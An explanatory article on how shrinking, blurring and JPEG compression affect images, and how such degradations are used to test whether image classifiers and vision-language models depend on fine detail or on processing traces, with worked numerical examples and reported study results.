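# Reduced resolution, blur and JPEG compression as tests of whether image classifiers rely on fine detail

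## What shrinking, blurring and JPEG compression remove from an image

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog", "pneumonia" or "AI-generated". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures, but this procedure does not determine which properties of a picture the network uses. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may use the outline of the head, the texture of the fur, or a faint mark that one camera or file format left on most of the cat pictures and few of the dog pictures. If the test pictures come from the same sources as the training pictures, accuracy alone cannot show which of these properties the network uses.

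Fine detail is image structure that varies over a few pixels. Fur texture and camera marks consist largely of such detail, but people barely use it to recognise most objects. Researchers test whether a classifier relies on it by shrinking, blurring or JPEG-compressing images and checking how the predictions change. These tests are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. Accuracy may fall because the classifier relied on the detail, or only because it had not been trained on blurred images. The operation may also have disturbed a processing trace, a pixel-level mark left by a camera, scanner, resizing step or file format, that happened to correlate with the label. To choose between these explanations, researchers first need to know exactly what each operation does to an image.

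### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how fine a pattern is by the number of light-dark cycles it completes per pixel or per image width. Stripes two pixels light and two pixels dark repeat every 4 pixels, so their frequency is 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 56 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide. The finest pattern a pixel grid can hold alternates light and dark from one pixel to the next, at 0.5 cycles per pixel. The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of such stripe patterns with different frequencies, directions and strengths. Broad areas of light and shade can be represented with low frequencies alone, while fine detail such as fur, small print and sensor noise requires high ones.

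A low-pass filter keeps the coarse structure of a picture and weakens the fine structure; a high-pass filter does the reverse. Yedla and Dubey (2020), in *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency*, made both kinds of picture from standard test sets. Their high-pass pictures consist mostly of edges, and their low-pass pictures look blurry. But a low-pass filter softens outlines without removing them, because a sharp edge contains the whole range of frequencies.

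A common way to inspect a classifier is to draw a heatmap, which colours each part of the picture by how strongly it influenced the prediction. Heatmaps don't show the scale of the detail the classifier used. A bright patch over a dog's muzzle is equally consistent with a model that uses the muzzle's shape and one that uses its fur. Some signals also have no location. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) took the Fourier transform of each picture, averaged the strength of all patterns of the same frequency regardless of direction, and fitted a curve to the highest frequencies. This gave two numbers per picture, one for how strong the finest detail is and one for how quickly it fades towards the top of the frequency range. Using only these numbers, a simple classifier separated face photographs from the output of five image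 generators with 99.2% accuracy at 1024×1024 pixels. Every pixel contributes a little to both numbers, so a heatmap would have no particular region to highlight.

### Downsampling

Downsampling represents a picture with fewer pixels. To shrink a picture by a factor of four, from 224 pixels across to 56, the crudest method keeps every fourth pixel of every fourth row and discards the rest. The careful method first smooths the picture, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and then samples it the same way.

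Smoothing before shrinking matters because of the sampling limit, also known as the Nyquist limit. A cycle needs at least two pixels, one for the light half and one for the dark half. After a fourfold reduction, each new pixel spans four old ones, so the finest pattern that still fits has a period of 8 old pixels, or 0.125 cycles per old pixel. Any finer pattern that smoothing has not already removed appears in the small picture as a different pattern.

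Aliasing occurs when fine detail is sampled too sparsely and becomes a false coarse pattern. For example, if stripes repeat every 5 pixels and only every fourth pixel is kept, successive samples land four fifths of a cycle apart, which gives the same values as stepping backwards by one fifth of a cycle. The small picture therefore shows stripes with a period of 5 new pixels, or 20 old ones. In general, a pattern of frequency f sampled every m pixels appears at the frequency |f − k/m|, where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates aliasing with a photograph of a brick wall, which becomes noise-like speckle when shrunk naively but stays recognisable after smoothing.

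Whether a "resize" command smooths an image before shrinking it depends on the software. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that PIL, a widely used Python image library, widened its smoothing filter as the reduction factor increased, while PyTorch, TensorFlow and OpenCV did not at their default settings. They shrank the same face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels with different methods and compared the results using the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the features a trained network computes from two sets of images and is zero for identical sets. The FID between two of PIL's smoothing filters was 0.64. Measured against PIL's reference version, it was about 4.3 for PyTorch and TensorFlow and 7.4 for plain pixel-skipping. By comparison, the FID between real photographs and faces from StyleGAN2,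 a strong image generator of the time, was about 3. Changing the resizing library can therefore shift a network's features more than replacing real faces with synthetic ones. If an experimenter reports the image size but not the software, readers can't tell whether the classifier received smoothed images or images with false patterns.

Careful downsampling is useful as a test because it limits how much information remains. A 56×56-pixel picture holds 3,136 values per colour channel, one sixteenth of the 50,176 in a 224×224 picture, and no later processing of the smaller picture can recover what was lost. *Saliency Preservation in Low-Resolution Grayscale Images* (2017), which used photographs smoothed and shrunk to a height of 64 pixels, describes the procedure as setting a clear upper bound on the visual information available.

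Most classifiers take images of a fixed size, so researchers usually enlarge the shrunken image back to that size. This also returns objects to their original size in pixels, which matters because a change in apparent object size can alter predictions by itself. Interpolation fills the missing positions with weighted averages of the nearest known pixels, so it does not recover the lost detail.

However, enlarging an image can add structure. The simplest method repeats each pixel in a 4×4 square, which creates sharp, regularly spaced edges where the squares meet. Smoother interpolation hides the squares but makes each filled-in pixel an exact function of its neighbours, and this regularity is also a trace of the resizing.

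### Gaussian blur

Gaussian blur also replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, but it leaves the number of pixels alone. The weights follow a bell curve, exp(−x²/2σ²), where x is the distance from the central pixel and σ, in pixels, sets the width. The effect on stripes is simple to state. Blurring multiplies the contrast of a pattern with frequency f, in cycles per pixel, by

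exp(−2π²σ²f²).

Arslan, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025), in *Uniform Resampling vs. Image Blur*, give the same factor as exp(−ω²σ²/2), with the frequency ω in radians per pixel; substituting ω = 2πf gives the form above. Blur changes little when the averaging window is much narrower than a stripe, because nearly all the weight falls on pixels of the same shade. If the window spans several stripes, light and dark pixels get almost equal weight and cancel out. The table shows what a blur with σ = 2 does to four stripe patterns, with a fourfold reduction for comparison.

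| Stripe period (pixels) | Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Contrast left after blur with σ = 2 | After fourfold downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.031 | 93% | fits, with a period of 8 new pixels |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 73% | fits, with a period of 4 new pixels |
| 8 | 0.125 | 29% | exactly at the sampling limit |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.7% | does not fit |

The blur has no cut-off between detail it keeps and detail it removes. It weakens even the 16-pixel stripes, which the smaller picture can represent, and leaves a trace of the 4-pixel stripes, which are too fine for the smaller picture. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) notes that Gaussian smoothing inside neural networks likewise never reduces any frequency to zero, so some aliasing always remains after downsampling.

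How much the remaining 0.7% matters depends on the original contrast and on how the software stores the result. Stripes that vary by 100 grey levels above and below a mean of 128 vary by only 0.7 after the blur. If the software rounds to whole grey levels, the stripes survive as values of 129 and 127, too faint for a person to notice. Stripes with half the original contrast vary by less than 0.4 after the blur, so rounding removes them if the background is otherwise flat.

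A reported σ can also overstate the strength of a blur, because software cuts the bell curve off at a finite window. Yedla and Dubey, for example, used σ = 1.5 with a window 3 pixels wide as one of their settings. The formula predicts that 4-pixel stripes keep 6% of their contrast at that σ, but with only three weights of roughly equal size, they keep 38%. A blur described by its σ alone can therefore be several times weaker than the formula predicts.

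Arslan and colleagues found that shrinking a picture by a factor m and enlarging it again resembles a Gaussian blur with σ of about m/2, so a fourfold reduction corresponds to σ = 2. They searched for the blur that came closest to each resized picture, by pixel error and by a measure of structural similarity, on two sets of face photographs and on 120,000 small pictures of everyday scenes. In each case, the best-matching σ rose almost linearly with m. Their mathematical derivation is less firm than the measurements because it depends on how much of the bell curve they count. Counting 99.9% gives m ≈ 1.91σ, while 99.99% gives m ≈ 1.69σ, and they prefer the value that fits their data. The relation is a useful rule of thumb for choosing comparable settings, but it describes overall similarity. Two pictures can be close by that standard and still differ in a faint regular pattern that a network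 can pick up.

### JPEG compression

JPEG, the most widely used format for photographs, discards information in a less obvious way. The telecommunications standards committee that published the format specifies the core of the procedure (CCITT, 1992).

The encoder usually begins by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values, called chroma. People see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, so most encoders then halve the width and height of the chroma channels, leaving one pair of colour values for every 2×2 block of pixels. This step, called chroma subsampling, is ordinary downsampling applied only to colour.

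Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, starting at the top-left corner of the picture. It subtracts 128 to centre the values on zero and applies the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to each block. This turns the block's 64 values into 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one fixed wave pattern within the block, and the patterns range from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. This step loses no information apart from tiny numerical errors.

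The loss comes with quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient S by a step size Q from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number, and the decoder later multiplies that whole number by Q:

stored value = round(S/Q), restored coefficient = stored value × Q.

Larger steps round the coefficients more coarsely, and any coefficient smaller than half a step becomes zero. Commonly used tables assign larger steps to most of the high frequencies. The encoder then packs the rounded values losslessly, and the decoder runs the whole sequence backwards.

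JPEG quality, a setting from 1 to 100, scales the step sizes. In *jcparam.c*, a source file of a widely used JPEG library, Lane, Vollbeding and colleagues use the standard's example tables unchanged at quality 50. They multiply the entries by (200 − 2q)% for a quality q above 50 and by (5000/q)% for one below 50, then round the result and allow no step smaller than 1. This scale is a software convention. CCITT prescribes no default tables and gives its own only as examples, so "quality 80" in two programs can mean different degrees of rounding.

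The fifth entry in the first row of the standard brightness table is 24. It applies to vertical stripes with a period of 4 pixels, the stripes in the last row of the table above. Suppose the coefficient at that position is 50, which corresponds to faint stripes about 6 grey levels lighter and darker than their surroundings.

| JPEG quality | Step size | 50 divided by step | Stored value | Restored coefficient |
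|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 75 | 12 | 4.17 | 4 | 48 |
| 50 | 24 | 2.08 | 2 | 48 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

At JPEG quality 90 the stripes are unchanged, at 75 and 50 they lose 4% of their strength, and at 10 they are gone.

JPEG compression leaves two kinds of trace in the decoded picture. One is the block grid. The encoder rounds each block independently, so shades that ran smoothly across a block border in the original no longer quite match, and a faint step can appear every 8 pixels across and down. People can see the grid at low quality, and a network can easily detect it even at high quality because it repeats regularly over the whole picture. Cropping the picture later shifts the grid relative to the picture's corner, and resizing changes the grid's spacing, so the grid can also reveal these edits.

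The rounding itself leaves the other trace. After a save at quality 75, every coefficient at the position in the example is a multiple of 12, or very nearly so once the decoder has rounded the pixels. A second save does not erase the trace. Re-encoding the picture at quality 90, with a step of 5, changes the old values 0, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 to 0, 10, 25, 35, 50 and 60. A picture saved only once, at quality 90, would also contain values such as 5, 15, 20 and 30, so their absence reveals the earlier save.

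JPEG compression alters an image even at quality 100, the top setting. Parmar and colleagues found that it still rounds the coefficients to whole numbers and still subsamples the chroma channels in the software they examined. They also compared uncompressed 256×256 face photographs with copies saved at quality 75. The two sets looked the same, but the FID between them, which measures how far apart they are in a network's features, was 21, about seven times the FID between real photographs and StyleGAN2's faces.

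### Why the operations are not interchangeable

The three operations differ in more than how much fine detail they remove. The 4-pixel stripes show this. This time they have strong contrast, with pixel values of 228 and 28 around a mean of 128.

A blur with σ = 2 leaves 0.7% of the stripes' contrast, whatever that contrast was. Fourfold downsampling with proper smoothing turns the striped area into an even grey of about 128, which matches its average brightness. Without smoothing, the samples are exactly one stripe period apart, so they all fall on light columns or all fall on dark ones. The area becomes a flat tone of either 228 or 28, depending on where the sampling starts, and moving the crop by two pixels switches it from one to the other. Both versions lose the fine pattern, but the unsmoothed version also makes the area about 100 levels too light or too dark.

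JPEG removes detail according to both its frequency and its strength, whereas blur depends on frequency alone. If the stripes line up with the blocks as in the coefficient example, a swing of 100 grey levels produces a coefficient of 800. At quality 10 the encoder divides this by 120, gets 6.67 and rounds to 7, and the decoder restores 840, so the stripes come back slightly stronger. The faint stripes in the earlier example had the same frequency but vanished at the same setting. JPEG can therefore delete the faint grain of a surface and keep a bold pattern that is just as fine.

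JPEG compression and resizing also add block borders, aliased patterns and interpolation regularities to an image. Dzanic and colleagues note that compression can introduce high-frequency content through quantisation and reduce it through subsampling. Gaussian blur comes closest to only removing detail. If a classifier works on images blurred at σ = 2 but fails on JPEG files at quality 10, the block borders are a more likely cause than missing detail.

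### Three ways to run the experiment

The meaning of a test result depends as much on which images the classifier was trained on as on how the test images were degraded. The information available in degraded images is what some model could learn to use, whereas reliance is what a particular trained model's predictions depend on. An image may contain ample coarse information that a given model does not use, and a model may depend on fine detail that it could have done without.

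In test-only degradation, researchers train a classifier on normal images and degrade only the test images. This tests whether that particular model still works without the removed structure. If accuracy holds, the model does not need that structure to classify these images. It may still use the structure when it is present and rely on a coarser cue when it is not. If accuracy drops, the model may have relied on the missing detail, or the degraded images may differ so much from its training images that its internal features become unreliable.

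Retraining on degraded images means training and testing a new model on images degraded in the same way. Because the new model has trained on such images, unfamiliarity with the degradation can't explain its errors. High accuracy shows that the degraded images still contain enough information for the task. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that they don't, since another network or more training data might have led to better results. Neither result shows what information the original model used. The two designs can produce very different results for the same images. For example, Yedla and Dubey found that adding filtered images to the training set restored much of the lost accuracy.

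High accuracy after retraining also doesn't show what kind of information the new model uses. For example, a scanner's colour cast lies at the lowest frequencies and survives any blur. If the hospital that owns the scanner also treats most of the severe cases, the cast is a label-correlated signal, meaning a property unrelated to the task that occurs more often with one label. A model can use it as a shortcut as easily at 16 pixels as at 1,024.

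A re-encoding test checks whether a model responds to processing traces by changing only an image's compression or resizing history and seeing whether the prediction changes. The researcher might save the same photograph at quality 95 and again at 75, or shrink it slightly and enlarge it back, keeping the change mild enough to preserve the visible content. If the scores shift in both directions, the model is fragile in general. If the scores for images with a given history shift consistently towards the label that went with that history in training, the model has learned the trace as a shortcut. An unchanged prediction rules out reliance only on the traces that the re-encoding altered, and much can survive re-encoding, as the gaps left over from an earlier save show.

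An invented example compares the three designs. Every cat picture in a collection comes from a website that saves JPEGs at quality 75, and every dog picture from one that saves them at 95. A network trained on the collection learns to tell cats from dogs by the JPEG rounding. Heavily blurring the test pictures ruins its accuracy, so it looks as if the network relies on fur. A new network trained on blurred pictures does well because the shapes of heads and ears survive the blur, although the original network never used them. Re-saving the dog pictures at quality 75 makes the original network label them as cats.

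## How few pixels people and classifiers need

A 32×32 picture has 1,024 pixels, one forty-ninth as many as the 224×224 pictures that many classifiers take as input. Most fine detail, such as fur and small print, is lost at that size. Yet Torralba (2009), in *How many pixels make an image?*, found that people could still name the scene and several of its objects.

### Scenes and objects at thumbnail size

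Torralba showed observers pictures at resolutions from 4×4 to 128×128 pixels and asked them what kind of scene each one showed, such as a bedroom, a beach or a forest. According to the neuroscience blog xcorr, observers often beat chance even at 4×4. At 16×16, the size of the icon on a browser tab, they reached 75% accuracy on outdoor scenes. Indoor scenes needed more pixels. One reason is that kitchens and offices have no typical colours, whereas green suggests a forest and blue with beige suggests a beach. Outdoor scenes also tend to contain fewer surfaces, so a few pixels capture more of their layout.

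A year earlier, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman had measured in *80 million tiny images* how much accuracy people lose as resolution falls. Six people sorted 585 colour pictures into 15 scene categories, and six others did the same with greyscale pictures, at resolutions from 8×8 to 256×256. The researchers enlarged the small pictures by smooth interpolation, because visible pixel squares make recognition harder, and set no time limit. Reducing colour pictures from 256×256 to 32×32 removed 63 of every 64 pixels but lowered accuracy by only 7%. Below 32×32, accuracy fell quickly. Greyscale pictures had to be about 64×64 for similar accuracy, so colour made up for some of the missing resolution.

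In Torralba's second experiment, observers named the scene and labelled the objects in it. With 32×32 colour pixels, they reported four to five objects per scene, and 80% of the labels were right. Some of these objects are unrecognisable when cut out and shown alone. The xcorr blog reproduces a sink about 8 pixels wide and 4 high, which an observer labelled correctly in a bathroom picture.

Context makes this possible. The coarse layout and colours of the whole picture suggest a type of room, and the type of room limits what a blob is likely to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blob looks equally like a sink, a pillow and a sheet of paper. If 60% of bathrooms have a sink in that position and 1% have each of the other two, the probability of a sink is 60/62, or about 97%. The blob's own pixels contribute almost nothing to that answer. Observers were not told the type of room, so they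 had to work out the room and its contents together, using each guess to support the other.

An 80% score for naming objects therefore depends a good deal on viewers' knowledge of rooms, which can also mislead them. Viewers confidently describe one blurred picture as a street with cars and buildings, but the sharp version shows that the "buildings" are furniture.

People also did well when they had to find one particular kind of object. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman took photographs from a public 2006 test of car detection and shrank them to 32 pixels on the shorter side. Four people each looked at between 200 and 400 of them and said whether each contained a car. They missed around 10% of the cars but clearly outperformed the best algorithms of the time, which had the photographs at full resolution. Those algorithms, now long obsolete, relied on high-resolution cues for a task that people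 could do better without them.

People can still get some information from much smaller pictures. Searston, Thompson and colleagues (*How low can you go?*, 2019) reduced hundreds of paintings, birds and faces to eight resolutions. People could tell categories apart substantially better than chance at 2×2 pixels. Averaged over the three kinds of picture, they could also recognise individual images reduced to a single pixel. A 2×2 picture can hold only four shades or colours and their rough arrangement, and a single pixel holds only one shade or colour. Searston and colleagues conclude that people can distinguish complex pictures without encoding local features or knowing what the pictures show. But beating chance is a much lower standard than the 80% accuracy in Torralba's experiment, and telling two sets of pictures apart is easier than naming what is in them.

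### Tiny pictures as training data

The human results led Torralba and colleagues to build a dataset of 32×32 images. Over eight months they searched seven image search engines for every concrete noun in the dictionary database WordNet and shrank the results as they arrived. They collected 79,302,017 pictures for 75,062 nouns, which fitted on one hard disk. They labelled each picture with the search term that had found it, and many of the labels were wrong. To classify a new picture, they looked up the most similar stored pictures and used their labels. For common subjects such as people, this worked about as well as detectors designed specifically for those subjects.

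Researchers at the University of Toronto then checked the labels of a small part of this collection by hand and published CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 60,000 pictures of 32×32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, including cats, dogs and trucks, and the best networks now classify more than 99% of its test pictures correctly.

ImageNet is harder to classify. Its standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. In 2017 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter published copies of the whole dataset at 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16, mainly so that researchers could run experiments with less computation. A network they trained and tested at 32×32 named the right category about 59% of the time. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning the dominant approach in 2012, had about the same accuracy with full-size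 pictures.

So a network can reach 59% on ImageNet without fine detail. Fine detail does help beyond that, since networks of the 2017 generation exceeded 75% at full resolution. But like any result from retraining, the 59% doesn't show that AlexNet, or any other network trained on full-size pictures, ignores fine detail.

Networks have also predicted patients' race from chest X-rays of 4×4 pixels and identified which dataset photographs came from at 32×32 pixels. It isn't obvious what information they used in either case.

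### LR0.FM: full-resolution models on shrunken pictures

*LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) applied test-only degradation to ten foundation models, large networks trained on broad data for use in many tasks. The models came in 66 versions of different sizes and designs. All were trained on pictures paired with text, in most cases hundreds of millions of pairs or more.

Such a model can classify pictures without being trained on the categories. It converts the picture into a list of numbers, does the same with a phrase for each possible label, such as "a photo of a beagle", and picks the label whose list best matches the picture's. Pathak and colleagues used 15 datasets, including ImageNet and four of its variants, satellite images, textures, food, flowers, pets, cars and aircraft. They shrank each picture to between 16×16 and 128×128 pixels, then enlarged it to the model's input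 size. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 datasets for two models of about 150 million parameters each.

| Picture size before enlargement | EVA-CLIP | MetaCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224 (not shrunk) | 69.6% | 69.4% |
| 128×128 | 68.8% | 68.5% |
| 64×64 | 65.2% | 62.9% |
| 32×32 | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| 16×16 | 28.1% | 23.4% |

Both models hardly need the detail lost between 224 and 128 pixels. Their accuracy starts to fall steeply below 64×64. People's accuracy on colour pictures began to fall steeply at a slightly lower resolution, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

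To rank all 66 versions, Pathak and colleagues needed a single robustness score. The usual one is the share of full-resolution accuracy that remains at resolution n,

γ = 1 − (A_full − A_n)/A_full = A_n/A_full.

This score flatters models that were already guessing. On the aircraft dataset, where chance is 1%, one version of a model called ALBEF fell from 2.7% accuracy at full resolution to 1% at 16×16. Its score is 1/2.7, or 37%, almost the same as EVA-CLIP's average of 38%, even though ALBEF had hardly any accuracy to lose. The corrected score is

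Γ = γ × (1 − e^(−200E²)),

where E is the full-resolution accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. For ALBEF on aircraft E is 0.017, which cuts the score from 37% to about 2%. For a model 50 points above chance the correction makes practically no difference.

Another weakness of a plain average over datasets is that its ranking of models agrees almost perfectly with the ranking on ImageNet (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement) but barely with the one on the satellite images (0.26). Pathak and colleagues therefore weighted the datasets to make the overall ranking more representative, which raised the correlation for the satellite images to 0.49. They recommend this weighted score, called Weighted Aggregated Robustness, for comparing models. It is less suitable for measuring how robust any one model is, because some datasets get very little weight.

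Larger models generally kept more of their accuracy. The quality of the training data mattered more than the quantity. Models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset, usually did better than models trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more picture-text pairs. SigLIP, trained on 10 billion pairs, did worse than several models trained on far less data. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and larger input sizes both made models less robust. Versions built for 336×336 pictures lost more accuracy than those built for 224×224, probably because a 16×16 picture has to be enlarged more to fit them.

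A 16×16 picture contains the same information whichever model receives it, so if one model classifies it correctly and another fails, missing information can't explain the second model's failure.

On fine-grained tasks, where the categories differ in small details, the wrong answer was often a similar category. EVA-CLIP, for example, mistook a vulture for a bald eagle and a bubble for a balloon. Its internal features for 101 kinds of food form separate clusters at full resolution but overlapped at 32×32 and 16×16. Categories that aren't fine-grained can also be hard. The datasets fell into three groups by how much accuracy remained at low resolution, and the group with the least included ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of ordinary objects chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

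Pathak and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to classify the same small pictures more accurately. They froze the original weights and added a small set of trainable values to the model's internal representation of each part of the picture. They trained these values on artificially generated pictures, using none of the 15 test datasets, until the model's output for a shrunken picture resembled its output for the full-size one. MetaCLIP's average accuracy rose from 23.4% to 30.2% at 16×16 and from 47.0% to 51.0% at 32×32, but fell by 1.5 points at full resolution. The test pictures had not changed, so at least the recovered part of the original loss came from how the model had been trained.

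Pathak and colleagues tried five programs that generate a sharp picture from a small one by filling in plausible detail. All five lowered EVA-CLIP's accuracy on 16×16 images, from 25% to between 9% and 21%.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Current vision-language models answer written questions about a picture, and the answers often depend on very small details. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured the smallest print that seven of these models could read. Each test picture showed a random five-character code on a plain background, with a red ring around it to make it easy to find. Context can help a model recognize a sink in a bathroom, but it can't help with a random code. On pictures 1024 pixels wide, no model needed capitals taller than about 6 pixels to read half the codes. To reach the same score, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels high on those pictures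 and 12 pixels high on pictures 8000 pixels wide.

Most of that increase comes from resizing, because Anthropic's service shrinks large pictures before the model receives them. Vohra and Xu compared two settings, one keeping 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the other. If lost pixels were the whole problem, the size of the smallest readable print should differ by the same factor. On the largest pictures it differed by 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet, so the failures here do reflect missing information.

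The results for photographs were more mixed. Vohra and Xu asked two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, 601 questions about small details. They also tried cutting each photograph into up to nine overlapping tiles and sending these with an overview. Tiling raised both models' accuracy by about 17 points on the 297 photographs that the service would have shrunk. But it also raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet on the other 304, which the models received at full size even without tiling.

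Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, tested whether zooming into a picture helps models by supplying new pixels or by making the region larger. They gave three open models pictures with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals, or roughly a quarter of the width and height, and collected the questions that a model got wrong but answered correctly after a zoom into the right region of the original. They then repeated the zoom using only the pixels of the shrunken picture, cropped and enlarged by interpolation. This fixed 47–73% of the failures, depending on the model and the set of questions, while enlarging a random region of the same size fixed 1–3%. When they tried a range of enlargements, 68–94% of the failures could be fixed without new pixels.

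In most of these cases, the shrunken picture already contained the information needed to answer, and the model failed to use it. The percentages apply only to failures that zooming in can fix, and the researchers chose the region to zoom in on for the model. Even so, they are strong evidence that a wrong answer at low resolution doesn't prove the detail is gone.

Some questions stay difficult at any resolution. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 models on pictures from 224 pixels to 8K and fitted the error rate with the formula

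L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β,

where N is the size of the language part of the model, R is the number of units into which the model divides the picture, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The last term shrinks as the model receives more of the picture, while e∞ is the error that remains however large N and R become. For reading text and identifying objects, e∞ was close to zero in most kinds of scene. For reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes it was 0.78. A model that fails such a question at 224 pixels will probably fail it at 8K too, so its failure on the small picture says little about resolution.

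A steady score can be just as misleading when a model can work out part of the answer from the question alone. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that the strongest downsampling they tested lowered accuracy on MMBench, a general test, by about 5 points for the Qwen models and about 10 for the InternVL models. Removing the pictures entirely lowered MMBench accuracy by 47 points on average, so the models clearly needed them. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the average drop without pictures was only 12 points. For the smallest Qwen model it was 7, and distorting the pictures in various ways slightly raised that model's average accuracy. A model that keeps its score on shrunken pictures in a test like MMMU-Pro may be making little use of the pictures.

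## Why a classifier trained at one resolution fails at another

Classifiers also fail on pictures with more detail than their training pictures had, so missing detail can't be the only reason that resizing hurts them. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, on ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels. It correctly classified 63.2% of the test photographs at 64×64 but only 9.7% at 480×480. The larger versions had lost no detail, but their objects were several times wider in pixels, and the values reaching the network's last layer had a different distribution.

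### Apparent object size

When developers train a classifier on ImageNet, the software usually picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of a photograph's area and resizes it to a fixed size, most often 224×224 pixels. This produces many different training pictures from one photograph, which usually improves accuracy. At test time, the software resizes the whole photograph to 256 pixels on its shorter side and keeps the central 224×224. The network receives 224×224 pixels either way, but the objects in them differ in size.

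A square photograph 500 pixels wide might contain an object 100 pixels wide. The average training crop covers 54% of the photograph's area, so if it is square, its width is 500 × √0.54, or about 367 pixels. Resizing that crop to 224 pixels multiplies every length by 0.61, which makes the object 61 pixels wide. At test time, resizing the whole photograph to 256 pixels makes the same object 51 pixels wide.

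For a square photograph and a square crop, the ratio of the two sizes is

r_test / r_train = σ × 256/224,

where σ is the width of the crop divided by the width of the photograph. The smallest crops have a σ of 0.28 and would make the object 158 pixels wide, three times its size at test. A crop of the whole photograph would make it 45 pixels wide. Averaged over all crops, the ratio is about 0.80 by Touvron and colleagues' estimate. The example gives 0.84 because a crop of average area is slightly wider than the average crop.

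ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, so a pattern it learns in one corner of a picture also works in another. It has no comparable mechanism for size, so it handles dogs that appear large and small in the picture equally well only if the training pictures included both.

If objects are on average 0.80 times as large at test as in training, enlarging the test pictures 1.25 times should remove the mismatch. In the example, that means resizing the photograph to 320 pixels and keeping the central 280, which makes the object 64 pixels wide.

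### Activation statistics after pooling

The convolutional layers of ResNet-50 turn a 224×224 picture into a 7×7 grid with 2,048 feature values at each position. Each value measures how strongly one learned pattern appears there, and the network sets negative values to zero. Average pooling then replaces the 49 values of each feature with their mean, and the last layer computes the category scores from the 2,048 means. The number of means doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so the network also accepts pictures of other sizes. A 64×64 picture gives a 2×2 grid, and a 448×448 picture gives a 14×14 grid.

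The mean of four values varies more than the mean of 49, and it is more often exactly zero. If a pattern has a 74% chance of being absent from each grid position, independently of the others, it will be absent from all four positions 30% of the time (0.74⁴), but almost never from all 49. In a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel pictures, Touvron and colleagues found that the share of means equal to zero rose from 0.5% on 224-pixel pictures to 29.8% on 64-pixel ones, and the share above 2 rose from 1.2% to 11.9%. Training had fitted the last layer's weights to the distribution of means from 224-pixel pictures.

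### Accuracy across training and test sizes

The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet for each combination of training and test size that Touvron and colleagues tried without adapting the network.

| Training size | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 288 | Tested at 384 | Tested at 448 | Tested at 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 42.4% | 23.8% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
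| 128 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| 160 | 40.1% | 71.2% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 71.5% | 70.2% |
| 224 | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| 384 | 12.6% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 75.2% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Every network did best on pictures larger than those it was trained on. The one trained at 224 pixels did best at 288, close to the 280 expected from the geometry. The network trained at 160 did slightly better on 224-pixel pictures than the one trained at 224.

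Larger test pictures also contain more detail, which could have produced the same gains. To check, Touvron and colleagues trained new networks with crops of a fixed size, so that objects no longer looked larger in training. The best gain from testing on larger pictures fell from 1.4 points to 0.6 for a network trained at 224 pixels, and from 5.0 to 1.6 for one trained at 64. Most of the gain had therefore come from object size. But the new network trained at 224 pixels still scored only 28.1% on 64-pixel pictures, so the random crops contribute little to the large drop in accuracy at low resolution.

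Changes of a few pixels can also affect accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test size one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and dropped around multiples of 32, where the grid before pooling changes size, with a large drop just after 256. They therefore used only multiples of 32. Comparing a 256-pixel image with a 260-pixel one may measure this rounding effect.

### Retraining only the last layers

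Touvron and colleagues adapted a network to a new image size by retraining its last layer on the usual training photographs at the test size. In some runs they also retrained the last batch normalisation step, which rescales each feature using its typical mean and spread. They left the filters unchanged. The table shows the results for the network trained at 224 pixels.

| Test size | No retraining | Last layer retrained | Last layer and batch normalisation retrained |
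|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| 128 | 65.4% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
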